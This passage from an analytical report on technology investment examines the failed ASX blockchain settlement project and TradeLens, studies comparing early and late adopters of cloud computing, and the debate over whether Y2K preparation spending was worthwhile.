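The public recovers more from a failed company when others can use what it built. Buried fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Much of the money now going into AI data centers buys chips that age far faster. Webvan's warehouses were suited to a business that had just failed. Webvan's *Form 8-K* (2001) valued its property and equipment at $284 million in July 2001 and $159 million at the end of September, and warned that a sale might bring in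 a very different amount.

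## Blockchain: reviews of abandoned projects

Survival counts like the one for dot-coms show how many firms failed but seldom why. A review of an abandoned project can explain one failure step by step, because the reviewers see documents and question staff. But organizations mostly commission reviews after something has gone wrong and publish few about projects that went to plan, so a collection of reviews can't show how often blockchain projects failed.

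The most fully documented case is the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), which tried from 2016 to 2022 to move settlement of its share trades onto a shared ledger.

### Why ASX wanted a shared ledger

After someone buys shares, a process called clearing determines what each broker owes. Money and legal ownership change hands a couple of days after the purchase, in a step called settlement. ASX does both with a system called CHESS, which also keeps a register of who owns which shares. By 2015 CHESS was about 20 years old and ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, so ASX began to look for a replacement.

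According to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, ASX picked the start-up Digital Asset in January 2016 to build a prototype on a distributed ledger, and also invested in the company. The ledger was attractive because brokers, share registries and ASX could all work from one record instead of reconciling separate ones. In December 2017 ASX announced that the ledger would replace CHESS.

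The plan had already grown. ASX told the Parliament of Australia that in 2016 it had proposed a largely like-for-like replacement, but that the firms using CHESS wanted new services as well. It spent 2017 and 2018 collecting their requests. Its opening date then moved repeatedly:

| When ASX set the plan | When the new system was to open |
|---|---|
| Before March 2020 | April 2021 |
| Mid-2020 | April 2022 |
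| October 2020 | April 2023 |
| May 2022 | After April 2023, with no date |
| November 2022 | Project paused |
| November 2023 | Clearing in 2026 and settlement in 2028 or 2029, on a different design |

ASX attributed the early delays to the pandemic, its users' requests and its own unfinished work. Trading volumes also mattered, because ASX raised the required capacity to about 15 million trades a day after Australians made about 7.2 million on the busiest day of March 2020. Digital Asset said the early estimate had been two million a day, and that scaling the system, already hard, became impossible at the new level. ASX replied that two million was only the target for the prototype and that it had always wanted 10 million at launch. If ASX is right, the original design already had to handle more than the pandemic's peak, so the pandemic explains little of the failure.

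On February 10, 2022, ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". The next day its regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), told a parliamentary committee that "The technology has actually been built". ASIC's *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project* (2026) reports ASX's admission that the project had been rated "red" internally since December 2021, meaning it had significant unresolved problems. Six weeks after the February announcement, ASX warned of another delay, and in September it hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software.

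### What the reviewers found

Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) reported that Digital Asset had delivered 63 percent of the work for testing. Most of that was the system's functions, while much of the work on speed, capacity and recovery from faults remained. Accenture expected planned redesigns to affect about 45 percent of the delivered functions. If that proportion holds for all the delivered work, only about 35 percent of the total had been delivered and would be unaffected by the redesigns.

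Accenture traced the trouble to how a distributed ledger handles changes. Several computers have to agree on each entry and pass the result back before the ledger accepts it, which takes longer than writing to a single database. This delay, called latency, becomes a serious problem when many transactions need to change the same record, such as one broker's holding of a popular share. If two arrive together, the first succeeds and the second fails and has to be retried.

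Suppose that 10,000 changes affect the same record and each takes half a second. They have to go through one at a time, which takes 83 minutes. Batches of 100 would cut this to 50 seconds, provided a batch took no longer than a single change. But the ledger software limited batch size, and if only part of a batch went through, staff might have to repair the record by hand. Accenture reported that settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed because of data problems or ran out of time.

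The ledger did not bring large benefits to offset these drawbacks. Having many computers agree on a record is useful when no single party can be trusted to keep it. But ASX is the final authority on who owns what in its own market, and Accenture concluded that this removed many of the ledger's advantages. Brokers would at first have received snapshots through an ordinary data connection instead of holding a copy of the ledger. The designers accepted the extra delay partly so that ASX could offer brokers copies later.

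Accenture found the code consistent and about half as long as the equivalent code in CHESS, though few programmers knew the language. Digital Asset blamed the requirements, saying ASX wanted a transformed system that kept the old procedures, including netting, which offsets each broker's purchases against its sales before settlement.

Accenture's findings deserve some caution because ASX paid for the review and a year later chose Accenture to help install the replacement. But ASX reached the same conclusion in its own assessment, even though that conclusion was considerably costly for it.

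### What it cost, and who paid

On November 17, 2022, ASX paused the project. It wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million before tax, and its chairman apologized and blamed "significant technology, governance and delivery challenges", according to ASX (2022).

Brokers, share registries and software suppliers also had to spend money preparing to connect, because Australian share trades settle through CHESS. A stockbrokers' association surveyed its members, and the third who replied had spent a total of A$69 million. Computershare, a share registry, had spent A$15 million to A$20 million keeping more than 60 people on the project for over five years. Together these come to at least A$84 million, so the estimate of "probably tens of millions of dollars" by a committee in the Parliament of Australia's *Executive summary* is likely to be low. *Companies spent $250m preparing for ASX’s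 aborted blockchain-based clearing house replacement* (Korporaal, 2023) reported a much higher estimate from the head of FinClear, a firm that provides services to brokers. He said the industry had spent up to A$250 million, while ASX was offering a A$15 million rebate. FinClear had an interest in a high figure, and firms may also have reused some of the work.

Whether ASX decided badly depends on what it could have learned before committing. Its two-year prototype was a sensible small investment, but by ASX's own account the prototype had to handle only a fifth of the trades that the system would need to handle at launch. Suppose a full-scale settlement test would have cost A$20 million in 2018, and a bad result would have saved the A$250 million. The test was worth running if the chance of a bad result was above 8 percent.

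ASX had reason to put the chance higher than that. In guidance published in 2017, ASIC asked firms considering a ledger how well their plans would scale. Accenture told the committee that other exchanges and clearing houses were building prototypes to find out whether the technology could handle the load. ASX instead left its most uncertain requirements until late in the schedule, after its customers had hired staff and rewritten software. ASX was justified in building a prototype, but it decided to replace the whole system too early.

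Several weaknesses in ASX's management made an early commitment more likely. Helen Bird and William Klein, of Swinburne Law School, told the committee that ASX had never decided whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or a platform for new services. They also noted that ASX did most of its consultation after choosing the ledger, and that before 2022 no director had relevant experience of digital transformation projects. ASIC said that senior executives at ASX felt strongly about the technology, backed their own judgement and became overconfident.

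The overseers also fell short. In February 2022, nine months before the pause, the accounting firm EY judged that ASX's plan for checking the project was fit for purpose, subject to three recommendations. The committee concluded that ASX, ASIC, the central bank and the Treasury should all have watched the scaling risk more closely. It wanted them to hire more senior people who understood technology and rely less on consultants.

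### The replacement and the regulators, to late 2026

In November 2023 ASX chose a ready-made product from Tata Consultancy Services, which already supplied related systems in Finland, South Africa, New Zealand and Canada. It also split the launch in two so the whole market would not have to switch on one day. Clearing moved to the new system on April 20, 2026, at a cost of about A$125 million, according to FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026). EY's *Independent assessment of ASX's Assurance Plan for the CHESS Project* (2026) gives 2029 as the date for moving settlement and the share register, eight years after the original opening date.

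Until then, settlement depends on the old system. When ASX paused the project, it described CHESS as secure, stable and performing well. On December 20, 2024, CHESS failed to complete the day's settlement. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments System Board Annual Report* (2025), the bank then gave two ASX companies its lowest rating for operational risk, "not observed", which it had never used before. It raised the rating one step in September 2026, but its *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) stresses that the upgrade reflected specific improvements to CHESS and not better management of operational risk in general.

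ASIC took ASX to court over its statements of February 2022. ASX admitted that "progressing well" was misleading, and ASIC dropped two other allegations (ASX, 2026). The court ordered ASX to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million, plus A$3 million towards ASIC's costs (ASIC, *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct*, 2026). The penalty was for misleading the market, not for choosing the wrong technology.

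ASIC also commissioned a wider inquiry. *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026) found that ASX had for years put short-term financial goals ahead of investment in systems and people, and that the ledger project had left it further behind. The inquiry counted more than 120 external and internal reports on ASX's governance, capability, culture and risk management since January 2020, and concluded that the constant reviews had overwhelmed it. ASX must now hold an extra A$150 million in capital until it completes agreed reforms, and its chair claimed in October 2026 that it had reached a turning point (*Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages*, The Straits Times, 2026).

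### TradeLens

Twelve days after ASX paused its project, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced that they were closing TradeLens, one of the best-known blockchain ventures between companies. They had launched it in 2018 to replace the paper and emails that accompany a shipping container. Shippers, carriers, ports and customs offices would put documents and tracking updates on a shared ledger, and each would see the records it was entitled to.

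Nobody could run such a service alone. An importer that uses five carriers gains little from a platform that covers one of them, because it has to keep its old process for the other four. Partial coverage is also a problem within a single journey. If a shipment involves a carrier, two ports and a customs office, and each has joined with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the platform covers the whole journey only 24 percent of the time ($0.7^4$). Even if 90 percent of each group joined, about a third of journeys would have a gap.

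Maersk's competitors had reason to hesitate, because they would be sending commercial data to a system that their largest rival had helped create and whose future it partly controlled. In 2018 the head of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd argued publicly that an industry platform could not belong to one company in the industry. Maersk and IBM dropped their plan for a joint venture and set up an advisory board, and by the end of 2019 several large carriers had joined the platform, including Hapag-Lloyd. The Chinese carrier COSCO backed a competing network instead.

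Companies had signed up for TradeLens, but this did not bring in enough money to sustain it. When Maersk announced the closure in November 2022, it said that the platform was viable but could not support itself as a business because the industry had not fully cooperated. TradeLens went offline in early 2023. Maersk had an interest in blaming other companies rather than its own product, and neither Maersk nor IBM published a review like Accenture's. Still, the explanation fits what was visible from outside, since the platform ran for more than four years and rivals' public complaints were about who controlled it.

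### Technology, participation and governance

ASX had no trouble getting others to take part because it could set a date that its users had to meet. That power helped the project continue for too long. A company that relies on voluntary customers finds out early whether they want its product, but brokers would have connected to the new CHESS whatever they thought of it. The ledger's slowness in processing shared records was a technical limit, but it ended the project only because ASX had committed the whole market to the design before testing that limit.

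An older failure suggests that ASX might have struggled with any technology. In 1993 the London Stock Exchange abandoned Taurus, a project to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. The exchange had spent about £75 million on it, and financial firms had spent several times as much preparing for it. Taurus did not use a distributed ledger, but it grew steadily more complicated as the exchange tried to satisfy registrars, brokers and banks, each of which wanted it to preserve their own role. Canada's clearing house also postponed its move to a system based on Tata's product several times, and completed it only in 2025.

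An ordinary shared database could have supplied most of what TradeLens needed from its ledger. The ledger was supposed to reassure rivals that nobody could secretly alter the records, but they worried mainly about who would set the rules and prices, which no record-keeping technique could settle.

### Exchanges that held back

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which clears and settles most US share trades, runs the nearest American equivalent to CHESS. Its Ion project tested a ledger for settlement. In August 2022, three months before ASX stopped its project, DTCC began running Ion alongside its existing system on more than 100,000 real trades a day. The existing system remained the official record, so a fault in Ion could not have stopped anyone from receiving their shares. Other firms did not have to rebuild their software for Ion.

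DTCC also achieved faster settlement, one of the benefits that enthusiasts expected from distributed ledgers, without using one. In May 2024 the United States cut the time to settle a share trade from two business days to one, on conventional systems. ASX considered the same change that year and put it on hold. *ASX needs to bolster tech before shortening trade settlement, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that experts think ASX must strengthen its technology first.

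Germany's stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, and the country's central bank, the Bundesbank, began work in 2016, the year ASX chose Digital Asset, on a prototype that could settle securities against money. In 2019 the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, said that the prototype had been slower and more expensive than the existing method. The two organizations therefore learned from a trial roughly what ASX learned three years later, after committing its whole market.

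Both comparisons have weaknesses. DTCC has not published what Ion cost, so nobody can compare its spending with ASX's. DTCC and Deutsche Börse also ran their own experiments rather than simply waiting for others' results. ASX had an aging system to replace, and if it had only waited for ledgers to improve, it would still have been running the old CHESS in December 2024. Its better option in 2017 was probably to buy a conventional replacement and keep the ledger as a side experiment. Its second attempt is taking five to six years from choosing a supplier to moving settlement, so a similar project begun at the end of 2017 might have finished around 2023.

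### Tokenized settlement in 2026

Ordinary share trades in the United States, Europe and Australia still settle through conventional central systems. Distributed ledgers have gained limited use in what the industry now calls tokenization, which means recording a claim on a share, bond or fund as a ledger entry that the holder can transfer directly.

In December 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission cleared the way for DTCC's depository to offer tokenized versions of securities it already holds, in a limited three-year trial. The trial covers large companies' shares, some index funds and US government debt, and DTCC planned to begin in the second half of 2026. For its first work on government bonds, DTCC chose a network designed by Digital Asset, whose technology had earlier failed as a replacement for Australia's whole settlement system.

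The largest working use is in repo, short-term lending in which one firm sells bonds to another and agrees to buy them back. By late 2025 a platform run by the financial technology company Broadridge, also built with Digital Asset's tools, handled hundreds of billions of dollars of repo a day. A ledger suits repo better than share settlement because a few large institutions make a modest number of very large trades, so fewer transactions compete for the same record. Computershare had similarly argued to the Australian committee that ledgers might work in smaller and narrower settings even though they did not suit the existing share market.

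So DTCC may have lost little by holding back. When regulators allowed tokenized securities, it could draw on years of its own trials and choose among more mature products than ASX had in 2016. An early lead might be valuable if tokenized shares eventually replace the current system, but ASX's attempt did not give it one.

### How often projects failed

ASX and TradeLens are well known because they were large and public. A bank that tried a ledger for six months and stopped would have had no reason to tell anyone, while companies announced projects that never went far because announcements could lift their share prices. Small systems that work also attract less attention than large ones that collapse.

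The closest thing to a count of abandoned blockchain projects comes from Deloitte researchers, who in 2017 examined the blockchain projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of more than 86,000 projects, only about 8 percent were still active. Company projects may have fared differently, because most of the code belonged to individuals, many of whom were probably just experimenting. Among projects that belonged to organizations, about 15 percent were active. A proper estimate of the failure rate of company projects would need a list of them from around 2017, like the one Gill had for expert systems, and follow-up calls to each company years later, which nobody seems to have made.

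## Cloud computing: statistical comparisons of early and late adopters

Cerqueira, Alexandre and Portela (2023), in *Digitalization*, used several years of accounts from the same Portuguese firms and found that early adopters of cloud computing did better than firms that never used it, but no better than firms that adopted it later.

### First movers and followers in Portugal

Portugal's statistics office surveys firms about their use of technology every year, and selected firms must answer. It first asked about cloud computing in 2014. Cerqueira and colleagues classed the 6.8 percent of firms using the cloud that year as "first movers", their term for early adopters. Followers were firms that first reported using it in 2016, 2017 or 2018, and by then the share of firms using the cloud had reached 14.5 percent. Firms that used the cloud only for email did not count as users.

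Raw averages are a poor guide because the groups were so different. Non-adopters averaged 15 workers, first movers 48 and followers 54. To make the groups more alike, Cerqueira and colleagues estimated the probability $p$ that each firm would adopt, based on its size, capital and export status two years earlier. They then weighted each adopter by $1/p$ and each non-adopter by $1/(1-p)$.

Suppose that 10 of 100 small firms and 50 of 100 large firms adopt the cloud, so most adopters are large and most non-adopters are small. Reweighting counts each small adopter as ten firms and each large adopter as two, which gives 100 small and 100 large adopters. The 90 small and 50 large non-adopters are also weighted up to 100 each, so size no longer distorts the comparison. The method can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as how energetic a manager is.

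To compare first movers with followers, the researchers measured how much each firm's results changed between 2013 and 2019, which excludes any productivity advantage a firm had all along. They did the same for "big data", the analysis of large and varied sets of data, from 2015 to 2019, with 2016 as the cut-off for first movers. In the results below, value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services, and total factor productivity is output relative to all the firm's inputs.

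| First movers' lead in | Cloud, over non-adopters | Cloud, over followers | Big data, over non-adopters | Big data, over followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value added** | 12% | −3% (could be chance) | 10% | 10% |
| **Value added per worker** | 7% | −5% (could be chance) | 6% | 8% |
| **Total factor productivity** | 4% | −4% (could be chance) | 4% | 5% (borderline) |
| **Employment** | 6% | 1% (could be chance) | 4% | 2% (could be chance) |

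The cloud results are consistent with a small first-mover advantage in productivity but not a large one. The 95 percent range for first movers' growth in value added per worker, relative to followers, runs from 11 percent less to 2 percent more.

That conclusion depends heavily on the reweighting. Without it, first movers' value added grew about 20 percent less than followers', a statistically significant difference. The weights came from comparing adopters with firms that never adopted, so they may not make first movers resemble followers.

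### How early the first movers were

Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have used the cloud before the 2014 survey. They argue that their definition of first movers is still adequate because so few firms were using the cloud and Portugal was not a pioneer. But firms answer the survey at the beginning of the year, so most first movers had probably started by 2013. If so, the 2013 accounts are a poor baseline, and the comparison misses any gains from earlier years.

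The survey also covers only a sample of smaller firms each year. The researchers had about 35,600 usable answers from 22,800 firms, fewer than two per firm on average. A small firm first surveyed in 2016 could therefore count as a follower even if it had used the cloud for years. Both problems tend to hide an advantage for early adopters.

Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and Gartner placed cloud computing at its peak of hype in 2009. A Portuguese firm that adopted it by 2014 was early for Portugal but could draw on years of other countries' experience. The study therefore tests whether firms benefited from adopting somewhat earlier than others in their country. It can't show how companies fared if they committed at the peak of hype.

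Each extra year that a firm's managers had spent managing other firms raised the firm's probability of being a cloud follower by 0.6 percentage points, but did not raise its probability of being a first mover. This fits Jensen's prediction that firms good at evaluating information adopt later.

The big data result is the best evidence in the study for moving early. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the difference between the big data and cloud results to complexity, because big data requires more knowledge and preparation. In their results, better-educated workers increased the productivity gains from big data but not from the cloud.

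However, the survey asked about big data only in 2016 and 2018. A follower that reported using it in 2018 might have had only about two years to benefit by the end of 2019, while first movers had at least four. The gap could last or could close as followers catch up, and only later data could show which. The estimated gap is also imprecise, since the 95 percent range for value added per worker runs from under 1 percent to about 18 percent.

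### What fiber broadband revealed about British firms

Some firms adopt a technology because they are already growing, and weighting by size and capital may not remove that difference. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, addresses this by treating the arrival of fiber broadband as something that pushed some British firms towards the cloud for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

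Sharing data through the cloud requires fast uploads, which older broadband did not offer. Between 2009 and 2014, about 30 percent of Britain's telephone exchanges gained fiber. Firms near these exchanges got much faster connections, but beyond roughly a kilometer, fiber was little better than the old service. Some exchange sites dated from the 19th century, so firms' distances from them had nothing to do with the cloud. DeStefano and colleagues excluded firms that had moved and firms founded after the 2008 announcement of the rollout.

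As a simplified example of the method, suppose that firms near a fiber exchange are 10 percentage points more likely to use the cloud than similar firms elsewhere, and that their employment is 5 percent higher on average. If fiber affects employment only by leading firms to adopt the cloud, that 5 percent must come from the extra tenth of firms that adopted, so their employment must have risen by about 50 percent ($0.05 / 0.10$).

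DeStefano and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 8,251 firms, using data from 2008, 2013 and 2015. Among firms no more than ten years old in 2008, adopting the cloud raised employment by an estimated 14.3 percent a year and sales by 15.9 percent. Older firms showed no clear growth in either. Sales per worker rose in both groups, but by less among older firms, which also closed more of their sites.

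The estimate implies that over seven years the cloud made a young firm about two and a half times as big as it would have been, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 4.7 times. The typical young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the number of jobs involved was modest. The estimate applies mainly to firms that adopted because fiber arrived, which may have had the most to gain. An ordinary comparison of users with non-users gives a gain of about 42 percent for young firms over the whole period.

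The method fails if fiber helped firms in ways unrelated to the cloud, for example by improving their video calls. DeStefano and colleagues found no sign that fiber led firms to adopt other technologies, such as online selling or customer databases. Firms near the upgraded exchanges had also not been growing unusually fast before fiber arrived. These checks make the direction of the result credible, though its size remains uncertain.

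This is good evidence that young firms gained from using the cloud, but it doesn't show when they should have started. It also provides little information about firms that closed, because measuring growth requires data from at least two of the three years.

### Rented and owned computing in American factories

In *Economies before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2018) counted closures using census records on about 26,000 American factories a year from 2006 to 2014. They separated spending on IT services, which include the cloud, from the value of the computers a factory owned. Each year, 3.3 percent of factories up to five years old closed, compared with 1.3 percent of older ones.

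They compared the quarter of factories in each industry with the most of each kind of IT with the rest:

| Risk of closing | Young factories | Older factories |
|---|---|---|
| **Most owned equipment** | 26% higher | 15% lower |
| **Most spending on IT services** | 18% lower | 27% lower |

If the typical young factory has a 3.3 percent chance of closing in a given year, the chance is about 4.2 percent for those that invest heavily in their own computers and about 2.7 percent for those that use IT services heavily. Jin and McElheran's explanation is that a new business does not yet know what it needs, so buying equipment commits it to guesses it cannot undo, while renting lets it try services and stop using them.

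The survival figures support this argument's claim about owned equipment better than its claim about renting. Owning computers was associated with more failure among young factories and less among older ones, as the argument predicts. Using IT services was associated with better survival in both groups, so an unmeasured quality such as good management might explain that pattern. Young factories that bought many computers may also have been attempting riskier projects.

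Among the young factories that survived, owning computers was associated with higher productivity, by about as much as in older factories. A study of only the survivors would therefore have made buying equipment look safe.

Another weakness is the measure of cloud use. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024), a study of French firms, points out that Jin and McElheran could not separate the cloud from other IT services in their data. Their figure for IT services can include consulting, for example. Almost no factories can have been using the cloud in 2006, when their data begin, so part of the result must concern older kinds of outsourcing.

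### How long it took to use the cloud well

A firm can use the cloud without using it efficiently. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) measured efficiency with records of more than a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one provider between 2017 and 2023. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that a customer rents as if it were a separate computer.

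Brand and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of the computing capacity a firm paid for that it actually needed. Suppose a firm rents three machines and pays for 20 units of computing on one it never uses, 20 on one that is twice as big as necessary, and 80 on one of the right size. It needs 90 of the 120 units, so its efficiency is 75 percent. They judged each machine by its busiest periods over seven days, so they did not count spare capacity for a weekly peak as waste. The average firm's efficiency was 60 percent.

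Firms became 33 percent more efficient in their first year of using the cloud. Their gains reached 44 percent by the end of the fourth year and then stopped. This is slow compared with other kinds of learning. Brand and colleagues cite a car plant whose productivity leveled off eight weeks after it began building a new model. They attribute the difference to the reorganization that the cloud requires, because engineers who once used servers the company had already paid for now add to the bill whenever they leave a machine running.

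Companies that started later went through the same process. Firms that began in 2022 were about as efficient after a year as firms that began in 2021 had been after a year. Experience also spread poorly between divisions of the same company. When a new division started using the cloud, it was 34 percent less efficient than the company's experienced divisions, and it closed about two-thirds of the gap in a year.

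These improvement rates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only firms that used the cloud in every month of the period, and inefficient users were more likely to stop using it.

*Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity*, which identified adopters by their demand for staff with cloud skills, also found that gains grew slowly over time. In the long run, adoption was associated with about 6.9 percent higher sales.

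### How followers could catch up

Even if learning takes four years, Portugal's first movers may have had little advantage over its followers by 2019, because three-quarters of the improvement that Brand and colleagues measured came in the first year. A firm that adopted in 2016 would have been close to full efficiency by 2019, and one that adopted in 2018 would have been past the steepest part of the learning curve.

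The remaining gap would also have been too small for Cerqueira and colleagues' Portuguese study to detect. A beginner pays 44 percent more than a fully experienced firm for the same computing, and a firm with one year's experience pays about 8 percent more. If computing makes up 5 percent of the experienced firm's costs, the share that all IT made up in service industries in 2018, the beginner's inefficiency adds 2.2 percent to its total costs at first and 0.4 percent after a year. The study's estimates for value added per worker could be off by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

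Many Portuguese adopters may have had little to learn. The survey counted office software, file storage and accounting programs as cloud computing, and half of the first movers had no more than seven workers. A small firm that subscribes to an accounting program doesn't have to make technical choices such as the size of a virtual machine.

Early and late adopters may have performed alike because the kind of firm that adopts the cloud would have done better anyway. If the cloud itself caused most of the 12 percent lead over non-adopters, firms that started in 2018 should have lagged behind earlier adopters in 2019, unless the benefit came almost immediately. The British results make it unlikely that the cloud had no effect, but the Portuguese lead over non-adopters probably overestimates how much it helped.

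Late adopters that had caught up by 2019 may still have lost out while they waited. If the cloud raised a firm's value added by 5 percent as soon as the firm adopted it, a firm that adopted in 2014 and one that adopted in 2017 would look the same in 2019, but the earlier one would have had three extra years of the benefit, worth 15 percent of a year's value added. A comparison of 2013 with 2019 misses this difference. However, later adopters paid less for computing. Jin and McElheran report that Amazon charged 10 cents an hour for a basic machine in 2006 and that the price of comparable computing had fallen to a few cents by 2010.

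### Whether renting removed the sunk cost

A company that rents cloud services can start a project now and stop if it learns that the project doesn't work, which gives it much of the option value of waiting.

Suppose a company can buy servers for 100 that last four years and have no resale value, or rent the same capacity for 35 a year. After one year it will know whether its project works, and if not, it will stop. Ignoring interest, renting has an expected cost of $35 + 105p$, where $p$ is the probability that the project works. This equals the cost of buying when

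$$35 + 105p = 100, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.62.$$

Renting for all four years costs 40 percent more than buying and is the better choice only if the company thinks its chance of success is below 62 percent. Dropbox kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to cut costs.

Renting can also be a trial run for a later purchase. Jin and McElheran found that factories that had spent on IT services early on got more out of the equipment and software they bought later. *Economies Before Scale*, the 2025 published version of their study, describes a trade-off that changes as a business ages. Outsourcing gives a young business quick access to new technology, while ownership lets it build its own capabilities over time.

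Cloud computing also shortens lead times. A company may need up to 18 months to build its own data center, according to Jin and McElheran, while Brand and colleagues note that a provider usually supplies a virtual machine within seconds. A company that can get capacity that quickly has less reason to build ahead of demand as Webvan did.

DeStefano and colleagues found that British firms replaced IT purchases with rented services. Cloud adoption was associated with a 42 percent fall in IT investment per employee, concentrated among incumbents. But the growth was concentrated among young firms, whose IT investment showed no clear change, so avoiding equipment purchases can't be the whole explanation for their growth.

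A company that rents computing still has to move its data, train its staff and reorganize how they work, and it cannot sell any of that if it changes its mind. Providers also offer discounts to customers who commit to one or three years, which turns part of the rent back into a sunk cost. Renting would have saved a company in 1986 from owning a useless Lisp machine, but it would have helped ASX much less, because the ASX ledger project failed over its software and design after brokers had spent years preparing for it.

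The equipment is still a sunk cost, but the provider bears it. A provider can spread the risk over thousands of customers whose projects fail at different times, and it charges them a margin for doing so. This arrangement depends on many customers wanting the same general-purpose machines, so a company that needs specialized equipment may not find a provider willing to own it.

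## The year 2000 problem: countries that prepared and countries that did not

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in software and equipment that organizations already owned, so they could not avoid it by declining to buy something new. Preparing for it meant spending money to prevent a loss. Countries can be compared because they all faced the danger on the same night, January 1, 2000, and some had prepared far more than others, but the comparison is fair only if they were equally exposed.

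### The two-digit year

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1960s and 1970s that programmers stored a year as two digits, writing 98 for 1998. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) recounts that they either did not think about the end of the century or assumed their systems would be scrapped by then. A program that treated 00 as 1900 could go wrong whenever it compared dates. For a bill issued in 1999 and unpaid in 2000, it would subtract 99 from 0 and get an age of −99 years. It might then charge the wrong interest, reject the record or stop working.

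Programmers could fix the fault by storing all four digits of the year. A cheaper method, called windowing, tells the program to read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, which postpones the problem until 2030.

Chips embedded in equipment such as lifts and power stations were harder to deal with, because engineers first had to find out which ones tracked the date. People called this search "the world's greatest Easter egg hunt", according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), which draws on a conference of Y2K managers held in late January 2000.

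### What countries spent

The usual figure for the United States is $100 billion, an estimate by the Commerce Department that covers government and business. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the body that oversaw American preparations, lists it with three others, including one from the market research firm IDC:

| Estimate by | United States | World |
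|---|---|---|
| **Commerce Department** | $100 billion | |
| **Gartner** | $150–225 billion | |
| **IDC** | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| **A *Newsweek* journalist** | | $500 billion |

These estimates differ so much because organizations had no agreed way of counting. Many simply assumed a dollar for each line of code.

The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the national government worked more systematically than anyone else in the country and its program cost only A$544 million.

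Italy started late. Its official committee first met in February 1999, according to Quiggin. That month, the government asked parliament for 5 billion lire (about €2.6 million) to run the committee and its publicity, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni urgenti per l'adeguamento dei sistemi informatici e computerizzati* (1999). The Italian Senate was still considering the bill at the end of April. In September, a US Senate panel named Italy, China and Russia among the countries it was particularly worried about, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

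Very little went wrong in any of these countries. The Senate committee's list of Italian incidents includes failures at the Naples and Venice courthouses, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, faults in 20 small-town governments and errors in Telecom Italia's billing. The American list is longer, but the incidents are no more alarming. They include 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware and some Medicare payments that arrived a day late.

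### Quiggin's argument

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had questioned the threat in newspaper articles before the date, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The argument has four steps:

1. **Organizations already cope with computer faults.** Software has always contained errors, and designers of systems that must not fail build in independent backups. Dates had caused trouble before, in leap years for instance, without serious consequences.
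2. **Little harm occurred where people had done little.** Italy confined its repairs to critical systems, Eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem, and many small businesses and schools everywhere did nothing. None of them suffered much.
3. **Good evidence was available before the date.** Many organizations' financial year 2000 began during 1999, so their accounting systems met the new year early. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, and twice zero is zero.
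4. **Most organizations should therefore have chosen "fix on failure".** This means leaving a system alone and repairing it if it breaks. Quiggin would have made an exception for critical systems that have to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system, and repaired those in advance.

Small businesses are some of the best evidence for this argument because they can be compared with large ones in the same country. In February 1999 the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported that half of small and medium-sized businesses and over 90 percent of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, later explained that small firms had few reported failures because people do not report what they fix quickly. It added that over 70 percent of companies had Y2K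 faults before the date, almost none of which the public noticed. Quiggin points out that these are examples of fix on failure working.

Unprepared firms did have some trouble. According to the Senate committee, systems malfunctioned at more than 15 percent of small businesses in France, and some American shops that had not installed a free software update charged customers' cards twice. Firms can correct such faults afterwards. The comparison has a weakness, since firms that had done nothing by February 1999 still had ten months to act, and nobody knows how many did.

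### The Senate committee's reply

The Senate committee maintained that the spending was justified, and gave several reasons why countries that had done less also escaped:

- Outsiders knew little about how far other countries relied on computers or how ready they were.
- Observers underestimated how much work the late starters did in the last two months of 1999. The late starters could use American tools and experience, and some simply set their clocks back.
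- Multinational companies had pushed the countries where they operated to prepare.
- Where repairs were too late, organizations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty, and this worked better than expected.

The committee also argued that the risk, as people understood it in 1998 and early 1999, was too serious for a smaller effort.

Some of these reasons support Quiggin's view as much as the committee's. If a country could start in late 1999, copy what others had learned, set back some clocks and run the rest by hand, its approach was cheaper and worked nearly as well. Quiggin asks why Australia did not do the same. As with any new technology, someone had to go first so that others could learn, but that does not explain why several rich countries all had to be early. Young (2000) reports in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that started late usually met the deadline.

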